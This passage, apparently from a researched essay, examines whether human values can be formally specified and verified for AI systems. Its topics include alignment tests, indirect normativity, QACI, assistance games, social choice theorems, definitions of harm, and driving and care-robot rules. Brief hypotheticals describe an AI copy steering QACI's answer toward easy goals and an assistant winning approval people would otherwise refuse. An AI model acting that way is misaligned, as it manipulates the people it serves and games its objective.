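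A more basic objection is that no fixed reward function underlies his behaviour. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that experience and other people continually shape preferences, and gives the example of a person who prefers rock music at one time and electronic music later. A developer could accommodate such changes by making the reward function depend on the man's history. The assistant would then need new evidence about him whenever his history developed in a new way, because the old proof would cover only his earlier preferences.

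### Testing a robot against a known reward function

Suppose these problems are solved and the person's reward function is known. Checking whether a robot acts on it is then surprisingly easy under certain conditions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) designed a test for this in *Value Alignment Verification*. They call a robot aligned to within ε if, from every situation, its expected reward for the person is at most ε below the best possible, and exactly aligned if ε is zero.

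One of their examples is a robot that crosses an island of white squares to reach a green goal without falling into the blue water. The person's reward function gives 50 for the goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each water square. Suppose one route to the goal crosses four white squares, and a shortcut crosses two white squares and one water square. The person prefers the longer route, because −4 is better than −52. If the robot's own reward function gives w to a white square and b to a water square, it prefers the longer route only if

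4w > 2w + b

A robot with w = −1 and b = −1, which treats water as no worse than dry land, fails this test because −4 is less than −3.

Each such question gives an inequality, and a robot that satisfies enough of them must be aligned. Two questions are enough on Brown and colleagues' island. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over more white squares, and the other checks that it prefers white squares to water. The tester only has to find out whether everything the robot might do is also best for the person, and doesn't need to know the robot's exact reward function.

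The test is exact if the person's reward function is known, the robot answers truthfully and always does what is best by its own reward function, and both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features, such as the colours of the squares. Inferring an AI system's goals from tests is itself a hard problem. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given situation, no number of questions gives an exact result, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in that situation.

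Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who could construct any environment and read the robot's whole policy in each would need only two to verify alignment to within ε in all environments with the same situations and reward function. But no tester has that power outside a simulation.

In simulated grids, the tests that used the robot's weights or preferences were always right. Brown and colleagues then tried a driving simulation in which the tester had to learn the person's reward function from their preferences between pairs of drives. With a simulated person, the best tests were 100 per cent accurate, and one needed only six questions. With real people's preferences, a first pilot study reached 72 per cent. The pilot was small, but one would expect accuracy to drop, since the tester can't look up a real person's reward function.

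Even an exact result would prove alignment only in the sense of matching reward functions. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found no shared definition of alignment. They prefer to define it as a continuing process between people and machines, which a test could not establish once and for all.

### Christiano's indirect normativity

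Another approach avoids describing the person's goals by describing a procedure that would find them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave the first precise version. Take a mathematical description of a particular person's brain and imagine running it in a simulated environment with enormous computing power and as much time to think as the person wants. Whatever utility function the person finally writes down is U, the AI system's goal. (A utility function is a reward function for whole outcomes.)

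The resulting definition is mathematically acceptable, but nobody can carry out the calculation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is well defined even though no computer will ever count that far. The AI system would have to rely on estimates of U.

Christiano claimed only that this was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. It requires a description of the person's brain, which no existing technology can produce. The person also has to stay sane and well-meaning through an immensely long period of thought, and reach a conclusion that the rest of humanity could accept. The person might also try to predict the AI system that will use the answer,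 perhaps by running a copy of it, and that copy might push the answer towards something easy to achieve.

Being unable to compute U does not by itself rule out a proof that a system conforms to it. Mathematicians can prove bounds on the number of primes below x without counting them. For any x of 17 or more, the number lies between x/ln x and 1.26 times that, even when x is 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ and nobody could compute the exact count. But these bounds come from theorems about how primes are distributed, and there are no theorems about what a person would conclude after a million years of thought. Without one, a verifier can't show that U ranks curing a disease above causing it.

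### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

The successor to Christiano's proposal is QACI (question-answer counterfactual intervals), from Orthogonal, a small research organisation. Orthogonal's plan combines a formal goal, QACI, with an AI system that can pursue any formal goal it is given. QACI needs no description of a brain because it uses two computer files to pick out a person.

Before the AI system starts, a person receives a file of data, q, and some time later saves a reply. The goal depends on what the reply would have been if q had contained a question instead. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, define this roughly as follows:

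1. Consider every program that could be a complete description of the universe, and give more weight to simpler ones.
2. In each universe, look for a moment at which q is stored on a computer. For this, use one program that splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and another that puts them back together.
3. Replace q with the question, leave everything else as it was, and run the universe forward.
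4. Find the reply. It must carry a digital signature calculated from the question, so that a stray file does not count.
5. Read the reply as a piece of mathematics that gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1.

The question would be something like "return a good scoring of actions". Nobody could answer that in one sitting, but the reply can be a formula that calls the same procedure with further questions, so the person can in effect pass notes to another copy of themselves. The final score combines the results from all the candidate universes, and the AI system takes the action it guesses has the highest score.

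The result is a single function that assigns a number to each action. Leake and Persson believe they have filled in most of the critical details, but they assume a suitable signature function and a way to read text as mathematics. They also have not decided whether to average the scores or use a bargaining rule that would limit threats.

QACI is ingenious because the person's body, mind and relationships all belong to "everything else", so nobody has to model them separately. It relies on the argument from physics, since one of the candidate programs has to reproduce the world closely enough to contain this person. The search also has to find the right computer and not a planted fake, a risk Leake and Persson try to limit. Finally, QACI assumes the person would answer wisely.

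A proof of conformity runs into the same difficulty as Christiano's proposal. To prove that an action scores above 0.9, a verifier would have to prove what someone would have written in reply to a question they never received. It might be possible to prove a more modest claim about the other half of Orthogonal's plan, that the AI system picks whichever action it estimates has the highest score. That proof would not show whether the estimate was accurate.

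### Assistance games

An assistance game also leaves the person's goal unstated, but lets the system learn about it while the two of them work together. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the standard definition. A human and an assistant act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for the human's goal. The human knows θ. The assistant knows only a set Θ of possible goals and a probability for each, which it updates after every action a that it sees:

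P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

Suppose the home assistant initially assigns equal probability to the man wanting cake and wanting fruit, and assumes that he picks what he wants 90 per cent of the time. After he takes cake once, the assistant's probability that he wants cake rises to 90 per cent. If a wrong order carries a penalty of 1 and a question a penalty of 0.05, ordering cake without asking has an expected penalty of 0.1, so the assistant asks first. The approach is attractive mainly because a system that is uncertain about the goal has a reason to ask and to accept correction.

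Once the man has taken cake twice, the probability rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or nearly 99 per cent, and asking is no longer worth the trouble. If he is the man on a diet, the assistant is now almost certain of the wrong answer and has stopped asking. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, what the assistant learns from an action depends on the human's entire policy, because the policy determines how likely the action was under each goal. The assistant therefore needs the noisy-choice formula, or something like it, to calculate P(a | θ), and so faces all the problems of inferring rewards again.

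Unlike U or the QACI score, an assistance game can be solved by computers, at least approximately. Earlier work dealt with about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* handles about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms for a version of the game that repeats over many rounds, and proves a bound on how far the total reward can fall below a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned. But the algorithms prescribe how both players act, so the guarantee covers the assistant only if the human follows the prescribed method too.

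*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the assistant is uncertain which utility function the human has, but can't be uncertain whether the human has one. Similarly, the assistant can't learn any goal that the designer left out of Θ. Suppose the man wants to bake the cake himself, but Θ contains only goals about what he eats. The probability of his real goal starts at zero, and multiplying zero by anything gives zero, so the assistant will keep ordering cakes however many he throws away.

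## Whether human values can be put into one formal statement

Even a developer who knew everything about a group of people might be unable to write their values down as one specification. A person may have no ranking of some options, and different people's rankings conflict. Some philosophers also doubt that moral judgement follows rules that anyone could write down.

### Options that one person cannot rank

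In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that people have many ultimate values, such as liberty, equality and justice, which conflict with one another. He called the belief in a "single formula" that could satisfy them all "demonstrably false". He also denied that all values "can be graded on one scale", because that would mean a slide rule could make moral decisions.

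The claim that values conflict is separate from the claim that they lack a common scale, and only the second threatens a formal specification. A woman with one free evening cannot both visit her mother and go to a concert, but she may know exactly which matters more to her. Berlin offers plenty of evidence that values conflict but much less argument that they lack a common scale. Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh (2025) likewise note in *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that having many values does not by itself make options impossible to compare.

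A more precise argument relies on small improvements. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two were equal, any improvement to the legal career, such as an extra £100 a year, would make it the better choice. But it seems absurd that £100 could decide between them. The careers are therefore not equal either, so none of the usual three relations (better, worse or equal) holds between them.

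Some philosophers reply that one career is better, though perhaps nobody can find out which. Others compare "better" to "bald", a word with borderline cases that counting hairs wouldn't settle. Ruth Chang holds that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that examples like Raz's can't distinguish incomparable options from options whose ranking is vague.

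That seems right, but the difference matters less to a developer than to a philosopher. Whether the ranking is unknown, vague or absent, a specification has no justification for putting law above music. The difference mainly affects what the developer should do next, because research could fill a gap in knowledge but not in the values themselves.

### A set of utility functions

The standard theory of rational choice assumes that a person can rank any two options. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, dropped this assumption and kept the others. They proved that a set U of utility functions can then represent the person's preferences:

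x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

If x is a gamble, u(x) is its expected utility. When the functions rank two options differently, the person has no ranking of them. The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options but not others. So even if Berlin is right that no single scale exists, there may still be something formal to write down.

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends treatments to a patient who cares about both living long and staying independent. U contains two functions. The first, u₁, gives more weight to length of life, and the second, u₂, gives more weight to independence.

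| Treatment | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 8 | 3 |
| An older kind of surgery | 7 | 2 |
| Tablets | 4 | 7 |
| Tablets with home visits | 5 | 8 |

The specification can require that the system never choose an option that every function in U ranks below another available one. This rule excludes the older surgery and the plain tablets, and a verifier can check it by comparing numbers. The rule leaves open the choice between surgery and tablets with home visits. The table also reproduces Raz's puzzle, since home visits improve the tablets without making them better than surgery.

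Gambles complicate the check. Suppose a fifth treatment scores 6 on u₁ and 4 on u₂, and no other treatment beats it on both. A coin toss between surgery and tablets with home visits has expected scores of 6.5 and 5.5, so both functions rank the coin toss above the fifth treatment. The specification therefore has to state whether a coin toss counts as an available option.

The system can also meet the requirement at every step and still leave the patient worse off. Suppose she is booked for the newer surgery and the system moves her to plain tablets, the only alternative that day. This is allowed because the two functions disagree about which is better. Later the hospital stops offering the newer surgery, and the system moves her from tablets to the older surgery, which is also allowed. She now has a treatment that both functions rank below the one she started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia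 of Philosophy describes the same problem for a person who keeps switching careers. A developer could repair the specification by forbidding any option that every function ranks below one the system has already turned down. A verifier can still check this, but the system has to remember which options it has turned down.

The system still has no basis for deciding whether to recommend surgery or tablets with home visits. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) lists possible responses, including asking a person, choosing at random, doing nothing, and looking for a clearly better option. *The Specification Trap* objects that a partial order only postpones the problem, because when the system acts, it must apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or leave the decision to a person.

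This is true, but if neither treatment is worse, choosing either one violates nothing, so the proof remains valid. The proof is weak, though, since it would also hold for a system that always recommends surgery because the hospital earns more from it.

### Combining several people's rankings

Suppose that three housemates share a budget, which a home assistant can spend on an oven, a sofa or a television.

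| Housemate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Oven | Sofa | Television |
| Ben | Sofa | Television | Oven |
| Cara | Television | Oven | Sofa |

Two of the three prefer the oven to the sofa, two prefer the sofa to the television, and two prefer the television to the oven. Whichever item the assistant buys, there is another that a majority prefers.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn the rankings of a group of people into one ranking for the group. With three or more options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

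- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete ranking that never goes round in a circle.
- If everybody prefers x to y, the group's ranking puts x above y.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) adds the qualification that the rule uses only rankings and cannot compare one person's welfare with another's. It helps little that a home assistant only has to choose a purchase, not rank all of them, because a similar theorem holds for rules that pick a single winner, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out.

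*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in a model of random preferences, majority preferences become almost certain to contain a circle as the number of options grows. If three people rank options completely at random, any three options form a circle with probability 1/18. If 300 options are divided into 100 separate groups of three, the chance that no group forms a circle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. Real people's preferences are far from random, so this calculation exaggerates the danger, but a language model can give an enormous number of different replies.

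Designers can avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem by giving up one of its conditions. If the housemates were choosing a temperature, each would probably have a favourite and like other settings less the further they were from it. When an odd number of people have such preferences, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle favourite wins.

Another option is to give up the complete ranking. Let U contain one utility function for each housemate. The hospital's requirement then means that the assistant never buys one thing when every housemate prefers another. This rule satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions, but it excludes none of the three purchases.

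The assistant could also find out how strongly each housemate feels. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group in which each person, and the group as a whole, follows expected utility theory. He proved that if the group is indifferent whenever everybody in it is, the group's utility is a weighted sum:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃

Multiplying u₁ by ten leaves Ann's choices the same but gives her ten times the influence on W. Her choices therefore can't determine her weight, and somebody has to decide how a gain for Ann compares with a gain for Ben.

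If each housemate also has options they can't rank, describing each person's preferences takes a set of utility functions. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's theorem to this case and gives a condition under which the group must consider every combination of one function per person. With two functions each, three people have eight combinations and a thousand people have about 10³⁰¹. The group can rank two options only if all these combinations agree, so it can rank fewer pairs as the number of combinations grows.

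### Voting theorems and reward models

Developers of language models already combine people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to earn high rewards. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as an implicit voting rule that compresses the views of many raters into a single way of behaving.

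*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to this process and concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model with everyone while treating all raters equally. In Mishra's example, 30 per cent of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, while 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. The majority preferences form a cycle, since 55 per cent prefer output 1 to output 2, 75 per cent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 per cent prefer 3 to 1. Majority rule therefore picks no winner, although Mishra reports that it does.

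Mishra also uses the economist Amartya Sen's theorem about personal rights. Sen's example involves one copy of a scandalous novel. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man has the right to decide what he reads, "nobody" beats "the prude", and "the neighbour" beats "nobody". Yet both men prefer "the prude" to "the neighbour", so each outcome loses to another.

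Mishra concludes that no model can respect every user's private preferences. His example, about three statements on a political party, does not produce the circular ranking in Sen's theorem, because ranking the statements 2, 3, 1 respects both raters' rights and everything they agree on. Sen's theorem is sound, but a chatbot can give different people different answers, so the conflict arises only when people care about what it tells others. Mishra recommends building models for narrower groups of users.

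Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found a problem that is easier to fix. They proved that the usual way of training a reward model can fail two modest requirements when the reward is a weighted sum of a reply's features. The first is that if all raters prefer one reply to another, the reward model should too. The second is that if the majority's preferences form a ranking that the reward model could express, it should learn that ranking.

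An example shows how the first failure can happen. A reply with friendliness f and detail d has reward θ₁f + θ₂d, where the weights θ₁ and θ₂ depend on the rater. Sixty raters have θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 1, and forty have θ₁ = −2 and θ₂ = 1, so everybody likes detail but forty dislike friendliness. Three replies have (f, d) equal to (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each has a twin with 0.005 less friendliness and 0.01 more detail, which every rater prefers to the original.

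The raters compare all six replies. Training looks for the weights that minimise the sum of

ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

over every case in which a rater prefers reply a to reply b, where r is the reward. The result is θ₁ ≈ 0.25 and θ₂ ≈ 0.04. Each twin therefore gets about 0.0009 less reward than its original, against the wishes of all 100 raters. Comparisons between very different replies dominate the sum, and friendliness alone fits them well.

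Ge and colleagues construct another rule that meets both requirements, so the failure comes from the training method rather than from an impossibility like Arrow's. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that breaks the requirements less often than the usual method. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the usual method matches the Borda count if the reward model can give any reward to any reply. The Borda count, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another, respects unanimity but can overrule a majority. Requirements of this kind are good candidates for formal proof because they refer only to the raters' comparisons, not to what is right.

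### Deciding who will exist

Eckersley doubts that Arrow's theorem applies to AI systems, because they might be able to compare different people's preferences. He finds a deeper problem in decisions that affect who will exist, such as how a health service divides its money between fertility treatment and other care. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. To see how one of them works, suppose that a life at level 90 is excellent, that lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living, and that N is a very large number.

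| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | 1 million people at level 90 |
| Q | The same million at level 91, plus N others at level 1 |
| R | As many people as in Q, all at level 2 |
| S | As many people as in Q, all at level 3 |

Q seems at least as good as P, because everybody in P gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. R seems at least as good as Q if N is large enough, because R has no inequality and nearly everyone in it is better off. S is better than R, because everybody is better off. But P seems at least as good as S, because the lives in P are excellent. No complete ranking is consistent with all four judgements.

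Eckersley points out that learning the ranking from people does not help, because any complete ranking must violate one of the judgements. A partial order can avoid violating any by leaving pairs unranked, but Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two of the four steps unranked. If it left only one unranked, the other three would form a chain that ranked that pair too.

The system could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Since every complete ranking breaks at least one judgement, the probabilities of breaking each of the four add up to at least 1, so at least one of those probabilities is 25 per cent or more. Eckersley proves more generally that in a circle of n judgements, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being broken. A developer can choose which judgement to give up, but no proof can establish that a system with a complete ranking respects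 all four.

### Whether moral judgement follows principles

In 1979 the philosopher John McDowell argued that no set of principles captures what a good person knows. Someone who listed everything kindness requires and followed the list mechanically would eventually do something that a kind person could see was wrong. Jonathan Dancy extended this view, arguing that the same fact can be a reason for an action in one case and not in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but not once the borrower learns that he stole it from a library. A designer could add an exception for stolen books, but Dancy would expect that exception to have its own exceptions.

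Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that people learn words such as "kind" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Kind acts must share some pattern that learners pick up, or nobody could learn the word.

McDowell's view suggests that only someone who shares the concerns behind the word "kind" can see the pattern in kind acts. To an observer without those concerns, the acts might look like a random collection.

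Language models make that response less convincing. Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that they absorb human values from their training text, even though people cannot state most of those values. A trained model is a finite list of numbers, so any pattern it has learnt is already a formal object. Jackson and colleagues therefore seem to be right that some pattern exists. But nobody can work out the pattern from the numbers, and the model may have learnt a slightly different one that still agrees with people's judgements on its training examples.

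Heylighen considers a complete utility function impossible. He argues that there is no limit to the number of criteria for a good decision, and that the variables behind them interact to produce more outcomes than any computer could evaluate. This rules out listing every outcome, but not writing a rule that covers them all, just as a short program can add any two numbers although nobody could list all the sums.

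The length of the rule may be a more serious obstacle. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) defines a formal specification as a program that decides whether another program is acceptable, and mentions a conjecture that many tasks need specifications of more than a million lines. Dancy's endless exceptions may really be a very long but finite program. A verifier might still prove that a system conforms to a million-line specification, but somebody would also have to validate the specification, and no person could judge whether all its lines matched what people mean by kindness.

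### Defining harm

Harm is a good test case because nearly everyone wants AI systems to avoid it. The simple definition used for the chatbot compares what happens to a man with and without its reply. This definition gives the wrong answer if he would have found the same bad advice elsewhere.

In 2022 Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published a definition that can deal with such cases. It requires a causal model, a utility function for the person, and a default utility d, which stands for how well off the person should normally be. In outline, an action harms a person if two things are true:

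- The person's utility in the actual outcome is lower than d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Let R be 1 if the chatbot tells the man a dangerous dose, W be 1 if he reads a website with the same mistake, and O be 1 if he overdoses. He looks at the website only if the chatbot does not answer, so W = 1 − R, and he overdoses if either R or W is 1. In fact R = 1, W = 0 and O = 1. If the chatbot had said nothing, W would have been 1 and he would still have overdosed, so under the simple definition the chatbot did him no harm.

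Halpern's account of causation lets the analyst hold other variables at their actual values. With W held at 0, changing R to 0 prevents the overdose, so the reply caused it. The man is also worse off than if he had stayed healthy, which is a natural default. So the reply harmed him, as most people would agree.

Without the default, the definition would count every missed favour as harm. If a man decides not to give his neighbour golf clubs, the neighbour is worse off than he might have been, but no worse off than he was entitled to expect.

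Choosing the default is much harder in other cases. Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with a utility of 2, and the system recommends a treatment that raises it to 5 when another would have raised it to 8. The recommendation harmed her if the default d is 10, for full health, but not if d is 2, for her condition on arrival. The right default presumably depends on what patients are entitled to expect from this hospital, which cannot be determined from the causal model.

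The definition is precise about causation, where the simple one failed, but it takes the utility function and the default as given. In a further paper in 2023, Beckers and colleagues extended the definition to degrees of harm and to groups. They found that adding up everyone's expected harm can give unacceptable answers, which brings back the problem of comparing one person's loss with another's.

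Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims that any specification of harm must be incomplete. In Young's notation, O is the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I is the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures uncertainty about O in bits, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that if harm has a definition outside the specification, then

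I(O; I) < H(O)

The proof assumes that because O is external to the specification, it contains information the specification lacks, but that is what the theorem is supposed to establish. For example, a fair coin is external to a notebook, and the result of a toss has 1 bit of entropy. If somebody records the result correctly, the notebook contains the whole bit, and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

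Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, restates the theorem for cases where H(O) is greater than zero and derives it partly from the data processing inequality. The coin example also meets that condition. The inequality implies that processing a message cannot add information about its source, but it does not imply that any information must be lost. Young accepts that critics could challenge the assumption about external reference, and the coin example suggests that this challenge is warranted.

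Young's medical triage example is stronger. A system told to minimise harm must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Young proposes to measure H(O) by how much people disagree about such cases. If half of them call a decision harmful and half do not, no single answer can match everyone's judgment. But this shows only that people disagree about harm, which is a familiar problem, and not that every specification misses some fact about harm.

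Even if the theorem were true, it would matter less for safety than it appears to, because a specification can prevent harm even if it also forbids many harmless things. For example, the light curtain's rule contains very little information about harm, but it still protects people's hands.

### Specifications open to revision

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. Many values have what philosophers call thick content, meaning that they both describe and evaluate. Calling a joke cruel, for example, condemns it and also indicates what is wrong with it. A ranking of jokes would show that the joke is worse than others but not why. Expected utility theory also cannot determine which preferences deserve to be satisfied, since a sadist's preferences can be consistent.

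The utility assumption is widespread in the field, which often leaves human values undefined. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews papers ostensibly about value alignment and reports that so few defined human values that the researchers had to add this as a separate question.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. This helps with verification because people can agree on a rule without agreeing on a complete ranking or on the reasons for the rule. A rule such as "Never send a patient's records to her employer" is fairly easy to formalise. But "Act in the patient's interests", which is also a reasonable standard for a medical assistant, brings back most of the difficulties with utility and harm.

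In the 2026 version of *The Specification Trap*, Austin Spizzirri identifies the problem as closure, the point at which a specification stops responding to the activity it governs. He distinguishes four ways a system can be closed: its parameters are frozen, its objective is fixed, human oversight has stopped or become a formality, or the concepts it uses to interpret values no longer change. He considers a system closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed, even if its parameters still change.

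He thinks frequent retraining is not enough, because the system still pursues a fixed target between updates. For example, if a specification defines consent as explicit approval, an assistant that becomes skilled at winning people's trust may get their approval for things they would otherwise have refused. More data about approvals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the concept of consent needs to change.

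This is a good argument against writing a specification once and never revising it, but it does not show that closed specifications are useless. Spizzirri accepts them for limited tools that people monitor. He also concedes that open systems have risks, since their values might drift away from people's or others might manipulate them.

Openness to changing values is awkward for formal verification, because a proof applies only to a fixed specification and no longer holds once that specification changes. A developer could verify each new version before it takes effect, but there would be no time to do this if the system's values changed continuously, as Spizzirri wants.

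El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest specifying how people may change the specification. They observe that no society has a formula for the correct punishment of every crime, but democracies have constitutions that set out how to make and amend criminal law. They cite WeBuildAI, a system that helps decide who receives donated food. Its designers gave voting power to donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity that runs the scheme. Rules for changing rules are much easier to formalise than fairness. Tegmark and Omohundro's higher-level contracts have a similar purpose.

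Spizzirri anticipates a version of this proposal and replies that people also disagree about procedures, so choosing one only moves the closure up a level. That is true, and someone still has to decide how many votes the donors get. But people who cannot agree on a decision often accept a way of making it. A verifier could prove that the food charity's rule changed only after all four groups had voted, but not that the new rule sends food to the people who need it most.

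## Formal models of social relations and norms

A specification might have to describe much more of social life than voting procedures. People also depend on unwritten expectations, for instance that the driver in front won't stop suddenly for no reason, or that a carer will call for help after a fall. Researchers have turned some of these expectations into formulas and rules that a verifier can check.

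### Keeping a reasonable distance

The law of negligence requires people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could hurt others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, expressed this duty mathematically for driving, in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted a proof because road tests would take too long. They calculated that testers would have to drive a car about 30 billion miles to show that it causes a death less than once in a billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to its planning software.

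RSS aims to prove that a car will never cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from swerving into it, and it could avoid being boxed in only by staying off the road. The model formalises five common-sense rules, such as not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor.

The simplest rule is not to hit anyone from behind. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as anybody could reasonably expect. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, is still accelerating during that time. The smallest safe distance between them is then

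d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration while it responds, b is the braking it can be sure of, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels.

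Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), ρ is 1 second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The rear car needs 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe distance is 56.5 metres.

When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must start braking within ρ seconds, at a rate of at least b, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it stops, it may not start moving again until the gap is safe. Every dangerous period therefore starts from a safe gap and ends without a collision, with either a safe gap or the rear car stopped. The same argument then applies to each later dangerous period in the journey.

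If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h. Setting B to 10 m/s² prevents this collision but lengthens the safe distance to 61.5 metres. With no limit on B, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as stationary and leave 81.5 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

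The proof therefore depends on what drivers may reasonably expect of one another. Like the pedestrian model, it leaves out some possible behaviours, but RSS justifies this on the grounds that a driver who brakes harder than B is responsible for the collision. Assigning responsibility may settle an insurance claim, but it doesn't protect the passengers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers, and they accept that standards of care change over time and that courts clarify them case by case.

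Other researchers have since checked parts of the model formally. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane, where both share responsibility for avoiding a crash.

The proof also depends on each driver being able to consider neighbouring cars one at a time and obey the strictest resulting limit. If a courtesy rule were added that drivers should speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind, a driver with a braking car in front and a fast car behind would have to slow down and speed up at the same time.

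### Rules with exceptions

Conflicts like this are common when rules cover social life beyond driving. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for writing and checking such rules, called SLEEC rules after the five kinds of norm in the title. A SLEEC rule states what a system must do when something happens, how soon, and any exceptions.

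Their main example is a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are, in plain English:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they do not agree to it, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Both rules seem sensible, but they can conflict. If a woman falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the first rule requires a call by the third minute and the second forbids one until the fourth.

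Feng, Townsend and colleagues built a tool that finds such conflicts (*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, 2024). It translates the rules into logic and searches for a sequence of events that has not yet broken any rule but can only continue by breaking one. The tool can also check whether the rules are too strict or too weak. They are too strict if they allow no sequence in which the system does something it is supposed to be able to do, and too weak if they allow a sequence in which something bad happens.

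The robot's second rule is too strict. An unconscious woman cannot agree to anything, so the rule stops the robot from calling when she most needs help. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception so that it applies only if she is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether she answers.

To remove the conflict with the smoke alarm, they shortened the ban on calling from 4 minutes to 1. This always leaves the robot at least a minute to report a fire. But when there is no fire, the robot also respects her refusal for only a minute. An exception for fires would have avoided this. Both repairs make the rules consistent, so a consistency check can't show which is better.

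Feng and colleagues tried their tool on nine systems, including the care robot, a self-driving car and a hospital triage system. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, helped write 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool then took less than a minute per system to find 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, three of them among the care robot's 39 rules. It also found 38 cases in which the rules allowed something the writers agreed should be prevented. The writers were co-authors of the paper, although they had no part in building the tool. Even so, finding 20 conflicts that a careful review had missed is a good result.

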